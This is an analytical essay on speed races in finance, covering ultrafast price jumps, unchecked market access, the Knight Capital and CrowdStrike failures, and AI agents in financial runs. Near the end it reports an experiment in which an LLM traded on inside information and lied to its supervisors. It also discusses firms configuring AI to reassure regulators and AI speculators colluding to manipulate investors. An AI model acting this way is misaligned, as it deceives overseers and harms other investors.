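Of the 2021 events, 492 happened on a single day, 28 January, and 444 of those were in American Airlines. At the time, traders who had bet against certain companies by selling borrowed shares were having to buy them back as prices rose, which pushed prices up further. Without that day, the 2021 total falls to 969, which is still well above 2014, but two unusual years aren't enough to establish a trend.

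Three findings led Henrichs and colleagues to favour thin liquidity over rapid reaction as the cause:

- Spreads widened before an event began, so the market was already becoming less liquid.
- The biggest jumps in the quotes tended to follow only a small amount of trading, whereas a crowd of programs rushing to sell should produce a lot of it.
- Most events occurred just after the main session opened at 9:30 a.m. or after it closed at 4 p.m., when traders are still filling the book or are taking their orders out of it.

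They also confirmed, with much more precise timestamps, that a single jump in the quotes often accounts for most of an event. They attribute this to traders canceling orders, which leaves gaps in the book, and a market order then moving the price across one of the gaps. People can cancel orders too, so this doesn't require high-frequency trading.

A thin order book doesn't rule out a speed race either. A market maker that fears sniping has a reason to cancel its quotes within microseconds, so fast cancellations may have thinned the book. Golub and colleagues found a hint of this in 38% of their events, in which no trade took place at the best publicly displayed quotes. They interpret this as traders cancelling those quotes faster than the public feed could report it. Henrichs and colleagues had data only on trades and the best quotes, not the full order book or traders' identities, so they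 couldn't see who had cancelled what.

They go further than their data allow when they conclude, from the similarity of the events in different years, that the mix of traders doesn't matter. By the estimates they cite, high-frequency trading accounted for between 26% and 61% of American trading from 2006 to 2018. Fast traders were therefore a large part of the market in every year with an estimate, so comparing those years reveals little about what would happen without them.

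The best evidence that speed differences thin the order book comes from heavy rain, which disrupts the microwave links between Chicago and New York and temporarily removes the fastest traders' advantage. *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (Sokolov, 2017), a doctoral thesis, reports that during these disruptions market makers lost less to better-informed traders, liquidity improved and volatility fell. Because traders can't choose when it rains, this is much closer to an experiment than comparing one year with another. But these results are for ordinary trading, and extreme price jumps may not become rarer as well.

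### What fast traders do when prices jump

Testing whether HFT firms make price jumps worse requires data that identify their trades. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) used such data in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*. They studied unusually large price moves over ten-second periods, which are longer than ultrafast extreme events. On average, HFT firms traded against the move, buying as prices fell and selling as they rose. They found little evidence that HFT firms caused the moves.

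This is evidence against the claim that fast traders always withdraw under stress. A firm that buys after a sudden fall can profit if the price recovers, which gives it a reason to stay. Sokolov, one of Brogaard's co-authors, reports in another part of the thesis that this incentive was generally stronger than the incentive to withdraw during large intraday price moves.

But the pattern changed when several shares made extreme moves at once. HFT firms then took more liquidity than they supplied, probably because the risk was greater. A firm that buys one falling share can absorb the loss if it is wrong, but buying 20 shares that are falling together is in effect one very large bet. The fall is also more likely to reflect bad news for the whole market, in which case prices may not bounce back. HFT firms are therefore more helpful when the trouble is limited to individual shares than when it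 is widespread and traders most need someone to absorb their orders.

Even the reassuring half of this result is disputed. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) examined 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010 and shortened the window to 1.5 seconds. They found that HFT firms made extreme moves of that length significantly worse, and that slower traders helped the market recover. When they used Nanex's test to identify the events instead, the behaviour of HFT firms was ambiguous.

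The studies may disagree partly because they measure over different lengths of time. A firm that sells for one second and buys for the next nine could look harmful over 1.5 seconds and helpful over ten. If firms trade this way, the first moments of a jump are the most dangerous, and a study of ten-second totals could miss that danger.

### Do the jumps spread?

Most ultrafast extreme events are local. They do some damage, but nobody has shown convincingly that they set off failures elsewhere.

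In the 2007 and 2008 data, Braun and colleagues found that 91% of the seconds with an event had only one. The busiest second, at 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008, had eight events across six energy companies. All the prices fell, so news about oil could explain the cluster even if the falls did not spread from one share to another.

The harm can outlast the jump. Golub and colleagues found that the spread across all exchanges averaged 0.58% of the share price in the minute after an event, compared with 0.24% in the minute before. Someone who bought $10,000 of the shares would have paid about $29 above the midpoint instead of $12. Prices also don't always return to where they started. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of events had almost completely reversed after one trade, as one would expect if a large order had briefly used up the available orders on one exchange. But about 30%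 had recovered by less than a fifth even many trades later. News may have justified some of those moves, while others left investors with losses.

Turiel and Aste (2022), in *Heterogeneous Criticality in High Frequency Finance*, studied abnormal price jumps in 300 Nasdaq shares between January 2017 and September 2020, and counted how many shares jumped in the same minute. When fewer than about five jumped together, most were thinly traded. Larger groups more often included heavily traded shares such as Apple and Microsoft, which rarely jumped alone.

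Turiel and Aste suggest that HFT firms and arbitrageurs may spread price jumps between shares. A firm that reaches a loss limit in one share may stop trading in all of them, and arbitrageurs carry price changes from one share to others. This fits Brogaard's finding that HFT firms take liquidity when several shares move together. But one-minute data can't show which share moved first, and surprising news about interest rates would also move Apple, Microsoft and many others within the same minute. The jumps Turiel and Aste study are also much slower than the sub-second events, and their paper doesn't show that one kind causes the other.

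*The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (Levine, Hale and Floridi, 2017) makes the strongest case that small jumps can spread. On 15 October 2014, the market for US government bonds had a flash crash that began at 9:33 a.m. and lasted 12 minutes. An official investigation found no single cause. Levine and colleagues counted 13 ultrafast events in the three minutes between the opening of the stock market and the start of the crash. No other three-minute period in the previous ten trading days had more than five. They argue that trading programs detected the unusual number of jumps and moved money from shares into government bonds for safety, which suddenly drove up bond prices.

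The timing suggests a link, but the stock market was also much busier than usual that morning. One jump occurred for every 56,183 trades, compared with one for every 64,181 in the same three minutes a week earlier, on 8 October. Jumps were therefore only about 14% more frequent per trade than on a day with no bond crash. Levine and colleagues object to this adjustment because the jumps themselves may have caused some of the extra trading. They also acknowledge that they can't show direct cause and effect. Investors who were already worried about the economy might have been selling shares and buying bonds anyway, in which case the 13 jumps were a result of the rush to safety.

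## Software released faster than it was checked: Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Competitors in a speed race can also weaken a system long before anything goes wrong, by dropping safety checks to save time. This is hard to prove, because companies rarely record that they skipped a test to beat a rival. The best evidence concerns American stockbrokers, some of whom let customers send orders to the exchanges with no checks at all. In two well-known software failures, at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 and the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, missing checks let a small mistake do enormous damage, but there is much less evidence that anyone left the checks out to win a race.

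### Orders that nobody checked

Only registered brokers can be members of an American stock exchange, so a hedge fund that wants to trade there has to go through one. Normally the fund's orders pass through the broker's computers, which can reject an order that is absurdly large or exceeds the fund's credit. Each check takes a little time, so some brokers offered what traders called "naked" access. They lent customers their own exchange identification code and let them send orders straight to the exchange with no checks.

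Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, said in *Statement at SEC Open Meeting* that these arrangements existed mainly to give customers "a fraction of a second advantage". She compared naked access to letting an unlicensed friend drive your car alone. At the same meeting, Commissioner Aguilar (2010) warned in *Assuring Securities Markets that are Fair, Transparent and Efficient* of the temptation to sacrifice sound risk management "for the sake of speed".

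Both of them cited a research firm's estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of American share trading. One broker told the SEC that estimates ran from 10% to 38%, and even the low end is a lot of unchecked trading. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, which set out its new rule in November 2010, noted that customers used such arrangements not only for speed but also to keep their strategies secret and pay lower fees.

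The SEC worried mainly about how much a faulty program could do before anyone noticed. A fast program could send 1,000 orders a second. If it malfunctioned for two minutes and each order was for 300 shares at $20, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Smaller accidents had already happened. On 30 September 2008, Google's shares briefly fell by as much as 93% after one participant flooded an exchange with mistaken orders.

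Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because they thought it too dangerous. The SEC feared that "competitive and economic pressures" could force them to offer it anyway. Haldane described the same problem for market makers that slow down alone.

The SEC responded with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It requires every broker with access to an exchange to check orders for obvious errors and for breaches of credit or capital limits before they reach the exchange. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control the checks itself and can't rely on a customer's assurance that they exist. The rule also covers brokers' trading with their own money. Wedbush Securities, a broker, had argued in its comments on the proposal that applying certain checks to every order would remove the "speed differential" between those who checked and those who didn't.

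The SEC accepted that the rule would probably slow orders and reduce liquidity, and that it might limit automated trading by some small firms. It estimated that the technology would cost the average broker $51,000 to set up and about $47,000 a year to run. Some brokers replied that they would have to pay over $1 million a year. The SEC kept its estimate because it believed most brokers already had nearly everything they needed.

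Naked access is strong evidence that racing leads firms to drop checks, because firms knowingly gave them up to gain a fraction of a second over rivals. But the SEC was trying to prevent a systemic failure and did not claim that naked access had already caused one.

### Checks that some strategies skipped

Even after the rule, trading firms were tempted to cut checks for speed. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) drew on interviews with more than 30 people and firms from across the industry. Most of the interviewed trading firms that built their own systems said they ran fewer checks on some strategies than on others to reduce latency. These interviews are the most direct evidence of the practice, but they don't show how common it was across the industry, and running fewer checks is very different from running none.

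A few firms also told the researchers that they would tweak old code and put it into live trading within minutes. One firm had two programs run out of control, the second because of a bug introduced while fixing the error behind the first.

Such accidents were common. Two of the four brokers that handled clearing (the settlement of trades), two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money and every exchange in the study had dealt with at least one runaway program. But the Chicago Fed found no clear pattern in the causes, so it would be wrong to blame them all on racing. It also found that some brokers relied entirely on the exchange to catch bad orders. An exchange's checks have the advantage of slowing everyone equally, but not all of them could stop every kind of mistake.

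Information about completed trades often travelled much more slowly than the orders. Some exchanges sent firms a copy of their trades within microseconds, while others took hours or waited until the end of the day. So a firm could have the fastest order system in the market and still not know how much it owned. The same mismatch between fast actions and slow information can make the delay equation unstable.

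### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was one of the biggest firms in American share trading, handling about 10% of all trading in listed shares for customers and for itself. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC order that settled the case against it, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

The New York Stock Exchange planned to launch a new program for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. To take part, Knight had to change its order router, the software that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, the router might send ten orders for 100 shares each. It has to count the shares as they arrive so that it stops sending orders once the customer's order is filled.

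The router still contained Power Peg, an old feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares had been traded, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg would keep sending orders if switched on, even after the original order had been filled, but nothing switched it on for seven years.

The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight began installing it on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician forgot to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to review the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. On seven servers the switch now started the new program, but on the eighth it started Power Peg.

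The first warnings came before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in.

After trading opened at 9:30, the eighth server received 212 small customer orders and sent out millions of its own in response. In about 45 minutes these orders produced 4 million trades in 154 different shares, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. The Chicago Fed, writing a couple of months after the accident, gave an earlier figure of $440 million.

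Knight's senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened. Unlike the trading firm that went bust in 16 seconds in 2003, Knight knew something was wrong while it was happening, but its staff couldn't stop it. The positions were collecting in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't stop trading. Staff had to rely on a screen that didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. They had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router.

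Knight's staff tried to repair the router while it was still sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. If someone had disconnected the router after five minutes, only about a ninth of the trades would have gone through, assuming a constant rate of trading.

### Was Knight in a hurry?

Some evidence suggests that Knight was under time pressure. The SEC approved the exchange's program on 3 July, so brokers had 29 days' notice that it would definitely launch on 1 August. Knight started installing its code five days before the launch, with a weekend in between. A broker that wasn't ready on the first day might have lost customers to one that was.

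But the SEC blamed missing controls and reviews, and its account of the release doesn't describe anyone skipping a step to meet the deadline. The most dangerous mistake had been made seven years earlier. Knight also installed the code on a few servers at a time, which was more cautious than installing it everywhere at once but gave little protection because the code had no real orders to handle until the morning of the launch.

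The missing checks would not have slowed Knight's trading. A second technician could have compared the eight servers in a few minutes, days before any order arrived. The SEC thought that such a double-check could have prevented the accident. Other groups at Knight already had written procedures for releasing code, which suggests that the firm knew how to do this but had neglected it in one place.

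Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data to set live prices. It fixed the system involved without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The market access rule already applied to Knight by then, and the SEC (2013) later announced that the firm would pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule. This record looks more like ordinary neglect than a result of competition, though competition may have made managers reluctant to spend time on controls.

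Speed did make the neglect far more expensive. A clerk who misread 212 orders could not have made 4 million trades before someone stopped them. But a fast router could multiply an error just as much in a market with no prize for being first, so this is an argument about speed rather than racing.

The error did some limited damage outside Knight. In 37 shares, Knight's mistaken trades made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors got worse prices than they should have, and others got better ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. Three online brokers temporarily stopped sending it their customers' trades, and the next summer it combined with another trading firm, GETCO. But Knight bore most of the loss, and the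 market as a whole kept working. By the test used for the Flash Crash, the error was a disaster for Knight but at most a brief, partial failure of the system.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike sells software that checks customers' computers for signs of an attack. Part of this software, which the company calls a sensor, runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can monitor almost everything the computer does and start before most malicious programs. But an error in the kernel can crash the whole machine.

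CrowdStrike updates its sensors in two ways. New versions of the software go through long testing and Microsoft's certification program. Between versions, the company sends out small files that describe new patterns of suspicious behaviour for the existing software to look for. It can send these much more often because they contain data and no new code. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

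CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company released a new version of the sensor that could look for attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to talk to each other. The version's definition file listed 21 pieces of information to compare with each pattern, but the code supplied only 20.

Nobody noticed because no pattern had yet required the software to look up a value for the twenty-first and last field. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had a wildcard there, which means "accept anything", so the software had no reason to look. The first few patterns that the company sent to customers also had a wildcard there, and they worked.

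On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a particular value in the twenty-first field. A checking program called the Content Validator approved the file because it, too, had been written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. The next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity, the sensor tried to read the twenty-first value, read memory past the end of its list, and crashed the computer.

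CrowdStrike had not run the new patterns on a test machine before releasing them. In its preliminary review, quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the company explained that it had relied on tests from March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" and its earlier successes. Each of these was a reason to think the file was probably safe.

Recovery took days because many of the computers were stuck restarting over and over and couldn't easily download a correction. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of Windows sensors online had returned to more than 97% of its level in the week before the update by 24 July, and to about 99% by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation.

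On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike wrote a program to catch mismatched counts, and within a week it had added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It now tests every new pattern and releases it in stages, first to a small group of machines and then to larger groups, waiting at each stage to see whether anything breaks. Customers can choose where and when they receive the updates.

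### Why defenders want updates immediately

CrowdStrike describes these files as a way to respond to threats at "operational speed". Speed matters because attackers who find a new way into computers can use it until the defenders' update arrives. The same applies to a patch, an update that repairs a flaw in software, which users need to install before attackers exploit the flaw. This is a speed race because installing a patch quickly doesn't help if the attacker was quicker.

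Automated tools that search software for flaws can speed up both attackers and defenders. If the tools let attackers exploit a flaw days earlier, defenders lose days they might have spent testing a patch. Releasing the patch untested may break the computers it is meant to protect, but testing it first may delay it until after the attack.

Suppose a company protects a million computers, and one update in 1,000 contains a fault that crashes every machine it reaches. Each hour, attackers break into one unprotected computer in 10,000 in the slow case and one in 1,000 in the fast case. The company can send the update to everyone at once, try it on its own machines for five minutes, or send it to 1% of customers and wait an hour. Assume that both kinds of test always reveal the fault. These numbers are invented, and the table gives averages per update.

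| Release plan | Computers crashed | Broken into during the wait, slow attackers | Broken into during the wait, fast attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Five-minute test first | 0 | 8 | 83 |
| 1% of customers, then wait an hour | 10 | 99 | 990 |

Against slow attackers, either the one-hour test or the five-minute test is far better than none. When the attackers become ten times faster, waiting an hour does as much harm as sending the update to everyone at once, but the five-minute test is still well worth doing. Faster attackers are therefore a good reason to shorten tests, though only very fast attackers would justify skipping a five-minute test.

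The CrowdStrike fault seems to have been so simple that even a short test should have caught it. An ordinary Windows machine would very probably have crashed soon after receiving the new file. A quick trial in the company's own laboratory may miss faults that appear only on unusual computers, and a staged release is better at finding those.

The averages also hide whether the losses happen at the same time. A company that sends every update to everyone at once has no crashes 999 times out of 1,000, and then crashes a million computers together. Break-ins are more likely to be spread out, although a single attack can also hit many victims on the same day. A hospital whose computers fail can send patients to another hospital, unless that one uses the same security software. For a whole society, a million crashes at once may therefore be much worse than the same number spread over years. However,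 break-ins can do more lasting harm, because a crashed computer can usually be repaired but a data theft can't be undone.

Customers who control when updates are installed can weigh faster protection against the risk of a faulty update. A bank might take updates immediately on its office computers and wait a few hours on the machines that process payments. But a customer who waits is relying on others to go first and find the faults. If everyone waits, the update protects nobody and nobody learns whether it works.

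### One firm's loss and one supplier's customers

CrowdStrike had a fast way of sending out updates because it was in a race with attackers, but the race explains less about the fault itself. The mismatch between 20 and 21 values came through the slow, heavily tested route, as part of a full release, and stayed in the software for five months. CrowdStrike doesn't report that the patterns it sent out on 19 July were a response to an attack already under way, or that anyone skipped a test to release them sooner. Pressure for speed better explains why the file went to so many computers before anyone saw it fail, but this is an inference, because the company may simply have thought that such small files were harmless.

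The CrowdStrike outage was much closer to a systemic failure than Knight's trading loss was. Knight bore most of the loss from its own mistake, and its customers could send their orders to another firm. CrowdStrike's mistake mainly harmed its customers, who were connected only by a shared supplier. Their computers failed together because they ran the same software and received the same file, not because one infected another. Trading programs may crash a price together in a similar way, because they follow the same strategy. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the file and were unaffected, so organisations with a mixture of systems kept some of them running.

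A race is most likely to lead companies to skip checks like staged release, which delays the product and mainly protects customers. CrowdStrike adopted staged release for these files only after the outage. Knight's missing double-check would have protected Knight itself, which is another reason to doubt that racing explains its absence.

A race to respond quickly could also be one reason many companies share a supplier. CrowdStrike improves its detection by learning from the machines it already protects, so a supplier with more customers may learn of a new attack sooner and market itself as faster. If customers choose the fastest supplier, more of them will be running the same software when it fails. Nobody has shown that CrowdStrike grew this way, and companies have other reasons to buy from a large supplier, such as price and reputation.

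## AI agents in a financial run

Computers crashed together in the CrowdStrike outage because they ran the same software. Investors can also fail together in a run, when they rush to sell the same assets or withdraw money before others do. Central bankers now worry about runs involving AI agents, which are programs that can plan and carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. The evidence for this danger comes from theory and simulations, because few firms seem to let agents trade on their own yet.

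### Ten funds and buyers for four

Suppose ten investment funds each own $10 million of the same bonds, bought partly with borrowed money. Buyers have enough cash to take four funds' bonds at $9.5 million each, and after that the best offer is $6 million per fund. If every fund keeps its bonds, they pay out in full. But if the funds start selling together, the price drops, the banks call in their loans, and any fund that still has bonds must sell them for $6 million.

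| What the other nine funds do | This fund sells | This fund holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | $9.5 million | $10 million |
| Sell | $7.4 million on average | $6 million |

The $7.4 million comes from a four in ten chance of getting $9.5 million and a six in ten chance of getting $6 million. Even if nothing is wrong with the bonds, a fund does best to hold if the others hold and to sell if the others sell. If it expects the other nine to act together, it should sell once it thinks they are more than about 26% likely to sell.

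This is a speed race, because the first four funds to sell get more than the rest. Funds in a run race because they expect each other to race, whereas traders in London raced because news from outside the market had made a quote stale.

Faster machines don't help the funds as a group. The ten end up with $74 million between them instead of $100 million, whichever four get out first. A single fund that is much faster than the others may have less reason to panic. If it can watch them start selling and still beat them to the buyers, it can safely wait, because it will get at least $9.5 million whether or not they sell. It can no longer count on this once the others buy equally fast machines.

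The speed of the whole run also matters because buyers may need time to raise cash. Suppose more buyers would pay $9.5 million for the other six funds' bonds but need an hour to get the money. Every fund can sell at that price if the run lasts all day, but six can't if it lasts ten minutes. Racing makes runs shorter, but ten fast programs could cause an equally short run without trying to beat each other.

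### A model with human and AI investors

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to study how AI might change a run. The model has a very large number of investors, each too small to cause a crisis alone. A fraction μ are AI systems and the rest are people. Each investor decides once whether to run or stay, without seeing the others' decisions.

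The financial system's resilience is θ. A crisis happens if a, the share of investors who run, is greater than θ. If θ is 0.3, for example, a crisis happens when more than 30% of investors run.

An investor who runs gets 0, while one who stays pays a cost c, such as the interest on a loan, and receives b if there is no crisis. Staying is therefore worth b − c without a crisis and −c with one. If c is 2 and b is 5, that means a gain of 3 or a loss of 2. Each extra investor who runs makes a crisis more likely, which makes running more attractive to everyone else.

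Nobody sees θ directly. Each investor has a private estimate, x = θ + ση, where η is a random error and σ determines its size. Everyone also sees a public estimate, y = θ + σ_p u, where the error u is the same for all of them.

Without the public estimate, investors run if their private estimate falls below a certain cut-off. An investor exactly at the cut-off can't tell whether it is more or less worried than the others, so it treats every value of a from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that a is no greater than θ is then simply θ, and staying is worth bθ − c on average. The investor is indifferent when this is zero, which gives the threshold

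θ* = c/b

With the numbers above, a crisis happens whenever resilience is below the threshold of 0.4. A system with a resilience of 0.3 could have survived a few withdrawals, but it fails because too many investors expect the others to leave.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to have more precise private estimates than people. If investors' errors are spread evenly up to 0.1 in either direction, 30% of investors run at a resilience of 0.42 and the system survives. At 0.38, half run and it fails. If AI makes the errors ten times smaller, nobody runs at 0.42 and everybody runs at 0.38. The system still fails below a resilience of 0.4, so crises are no more likely than before, but they are more sudden and more complete. Sound systems also suffer fewer needless withdrawals.

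The public estimate can make a run harder to predict. If it is precise enough compared with the private ones, the model no longer has a single threshold. Over a middle range of resilience, it has two equilibria (outcomes in which no investor would gain by changing its decision alone), one where everyone stays and one where everyone runs. The ten funds face the same two possibilities. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make this more common, because many systems will learn from the same data and have similar designs.

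However, the two effects of AI on information work against each other. More precise private estimates make investors rely less on the public one, which helps preserve the single threshold. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that the shared information will matter more. This assumption could well be right if most firms buy their AI from a few suppliers.

They represent speed by the chance that an investor who tries to run gets out. AI systems always succeed, while people succeed with probability p. A person who fails gets the same payoff as someone who stayed. The threshold becomes

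θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

In the table, c/b is 0.4 throughout. If resilience is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the threshold equals the probability of a crisis.

| Share of investors that are AI (μ) | Threshold if people get out half the time | Threshold if people get out 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

### Quick exits without a race

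These figures support the claim that quick exits make a system more fragile, but they don't depend on a race. Among the ten funds, each one's chance of selling at a good price depends on how many others are selling. In the model, p is fixed, and an investor who gets out receives 0 whether it left first or last. The threshold rises with the share of AI only because more of the investors who try to leave succeed. Giving people a better banking app would also raise it. The threshold would be highest if everyone could get out instantly, even though nobody would then have a speed advantage.

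Danielsson and Uthemann discuss investors racing to exit before each other and cite earlier research on it, but their equations don't include this race. The equations also leave out time, because everyone decides at once. Their warning that a crisis could now take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks is therefore a judgement rather than a result of the equations.

The paper also predicts that AI will make markets calmer from day to day but extreme events worse. Its model has only a single decision about a single shock, so it can't be used to compare ordinary days with crises.

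They also argue that AI will be least reliable when people need it most. Firms will come to trust AI on small, routine decisions and then give it larger ones. But every financial crisis is different in its details, and the past data a system learns from may include nothing like the next one. This worry is reasonable, though it would also apply to slow AI, and few human traders have much experience of crises either.

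Danielsson and Uthemann cite the Flash Crash as evidence that fast programs can make a crash worse. They say such programs withdrew liquidity at the same time. Many firms trading individual shares did so, but the fastest traders in E-mini futures kept trading as prices fell.

Danielsson and Uthemann's best argument about racing is that competition gives firms a reason to remove human supervision, because a firm whose agent waits for a person's approval may sell too late. This is another form of the argument that racing leads firms to drop checks. It is plausible, but they offer no data on how many firms have removed human approval.

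### Agents that learn to run

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank research bulletin, describes experiments with two kinds of AI investor. Several independent agents held shares in a simulated mutual fund, which pools many people's money, and each chose whether to redeem its shares (cash them in) or stay invested. The researchers varied the strength of the economy. When it was very weak, the fund would fail whatever the investors did, and when it was strong enough, the fund could survive even if they all redeemed. In between, the fund's survival depended on how many redeemed.

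Some of the agents used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and updates its estimate of the reward from each. All of these agents redeemed, even when the economy was strong and there was no good reason to.

Anand and colleagues blame the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Redeeming always paid a small amount, while staying invested sometimes paid nothing because the fund defaulted. Each default an agent experienced lowered its estimate of the value of staying.

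Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing. Staying pays more on average, at 1.35. But if the agent starts with that estimate and moves it halfway towards each new result, a single default cuts it to 0.675. The agent then switches to redeeming and learns about staying only when it tries it at random. If the other agents have also switched, those trials are more likely to go badly. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a few bad experiences can lead a whole group of agents to wrongly conclude that redeeming is better.

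The other agents were large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They made decisions by reasoning about a written description of the situation. They never redeemed when the economy was strong. When it was at intermediate strength, their choices were unpredictable, even though the agents were identical and had the same instructions. Anand and colleagues analysed the agents' written reasoning and found that some predicted the other investors would stay, while some predicted they would leave. As the economy got stronger, more agents predicted that the other investors would stay.

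This result complicates the fear that firms using the same AI will all act alike. Identical LLMs disagreed in exactly the cases where economic theory allows two outcomes. When each LLM received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the economy's strength, their expectations became more similar and they chose the same action. Private estimates made no difference to the Q-learning agents, because trial and error had already shaped their behaviour.

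Speed doesn't explain either result. The Q-learning agents would have learned to redeem even if each decision had taken a week, and Anand and colleagues don't describe any reward for redeeming before the others. The experiment is better evidence about shared learning methods than about racing. It is also very different from a real market, where a firm that noticed its program redeeming from sound funds would probably retrain it.

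One could call the Q-learning run an algorithmic collision, because each agent followed its own rule correctly and the damage came from all of them doing so together. Collusion differs in that the agents benefit from acting together. Anand and colleagues contrast their "lose-lose" result with earlier experiments, including one by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in which trading algorithms all became better off by learning to coordinate without agreeing on a plan. Economists call this tacit coordination.

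Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes more recent research on such collusion by Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein at the Wharton School. They found that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

In principle, speculators could manipulate the price of a $10 share by buying it until it reaches $10.50. Positive-feedback investors see the rise and start buying, which takes the price to $12. The speculators then sell to them, and the price falls back to $10.

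A race to sell might disrupt this scheme. Each speculator would like to sell just before the others, and if one sells early enough, the price may never reach $12. The speculators have to wait for the price to rise, so competition between them could protect the other investors. But once they started selling, the first to sell would get the best price, so a manipulated rise could end in a run.

### Automatic lenders and direct links

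Danielsson and Uthemann think that financial authorities are already losing an arms race with private firms. They propose that central banks set up automatic facilities that would provide cash in a crisis without waiting for officials to meet. If a central bank has publicly committed to stepping in once prices fall by a certain amount, AI systems have no reason to follow strategies that pay only if prices fall further.

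Suppose a central bank promises to pay $9 million for the bonds of any of the ten funds that can't find a better buyer. A fund that keeps its bonds can then lose at most $1 million instead of $4 million. Selling is the better choice only if the fund thinks the chance of the others selling is above about 71%, compared with 26% without the promise. If the bank guaranteed $9.5 million, the fund would have no reason to join a run.

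But if the bonds turn out to be worth only $6 million, the central bank loses $3 million on each fund's holding. An automatic facility is meant to work without judgement, but it takes judgement to tell whether a price has fallen because of panic or bad news. Funds might also borrow more because they know the central bank will buy their bonds, and traders might deliberately push the price down far enough to trigger its purchases. The central bank could cap how much it buys, but then funds would race to sell before it reached the cap.

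Under the proposal for AI-to-AI links, a regulator's AI could query private firms' systems about how they would react to a rescue or a new rule. It would add up the responses, send the result back, and repeat the query until the responses stopped changing. The Bank of England already runs a similar exercise with people, but Danielsson and Uthemann think machines could do it much faster and over more rounds.

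The regulator would have to trust the answers, however. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves cite an experiment in which Scheurer and colleagues told an LLM to make money and obey securities law. When given private information, the LLM traded on it illegally and then lied to its human supervisors. A private firm might also configure its system to give reassuring answers. Even honest answers could do harm. Sending every system the same summary of the others' plans would create a new public signal, and a summary that predicted heavy selling could start a run.

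Danielsson and Uthemann also want authorities to have their own AI and to keep a register of the systems that firms use for critical work. These ideas carry less risk, but a register of individual systems wouldn't show how those systems behave together. Danielsson and Uthemann also doubt that authorities will build their own AI, so they expect authorities to rely on partnerships with private companies. Authorities might then use the same models as the firms they supervise and share their blind spots.

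They also suggest federated learning, in which firms train models on their own data and share only the resulting settings with a central authority. They argue that sharing designs and settings would reduce the advantage of the fastest firms. But sharing them could also make the firms' systems more alike, which they warn against elsewhere in the paper.

Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, agrees that central banks need simpler, more robust rules and should leave markets less uncertain about what they will do. He worries that AI agents could learn to predict people while people remain unable to predict the agents. He would therefore divide markets into segments so that people can still trade if the AI segment fails. But the human segment might lose its customers on normal days, as Haldane said slow market makers do, and then be too small to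 help in a crisis.

### How much agents trade

Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning makes up 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. This estimate does not measure trading by AI agents, because a program can use machine learning to split a large order into smaller ones after a person has decided what to sell and when.

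In October 2026, the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published a survey that covered firms' use of AI agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. This suggests that agents are common in finance but do not commonly trade on their own, though the survey did not count trades and covered only firms that chose to take part.

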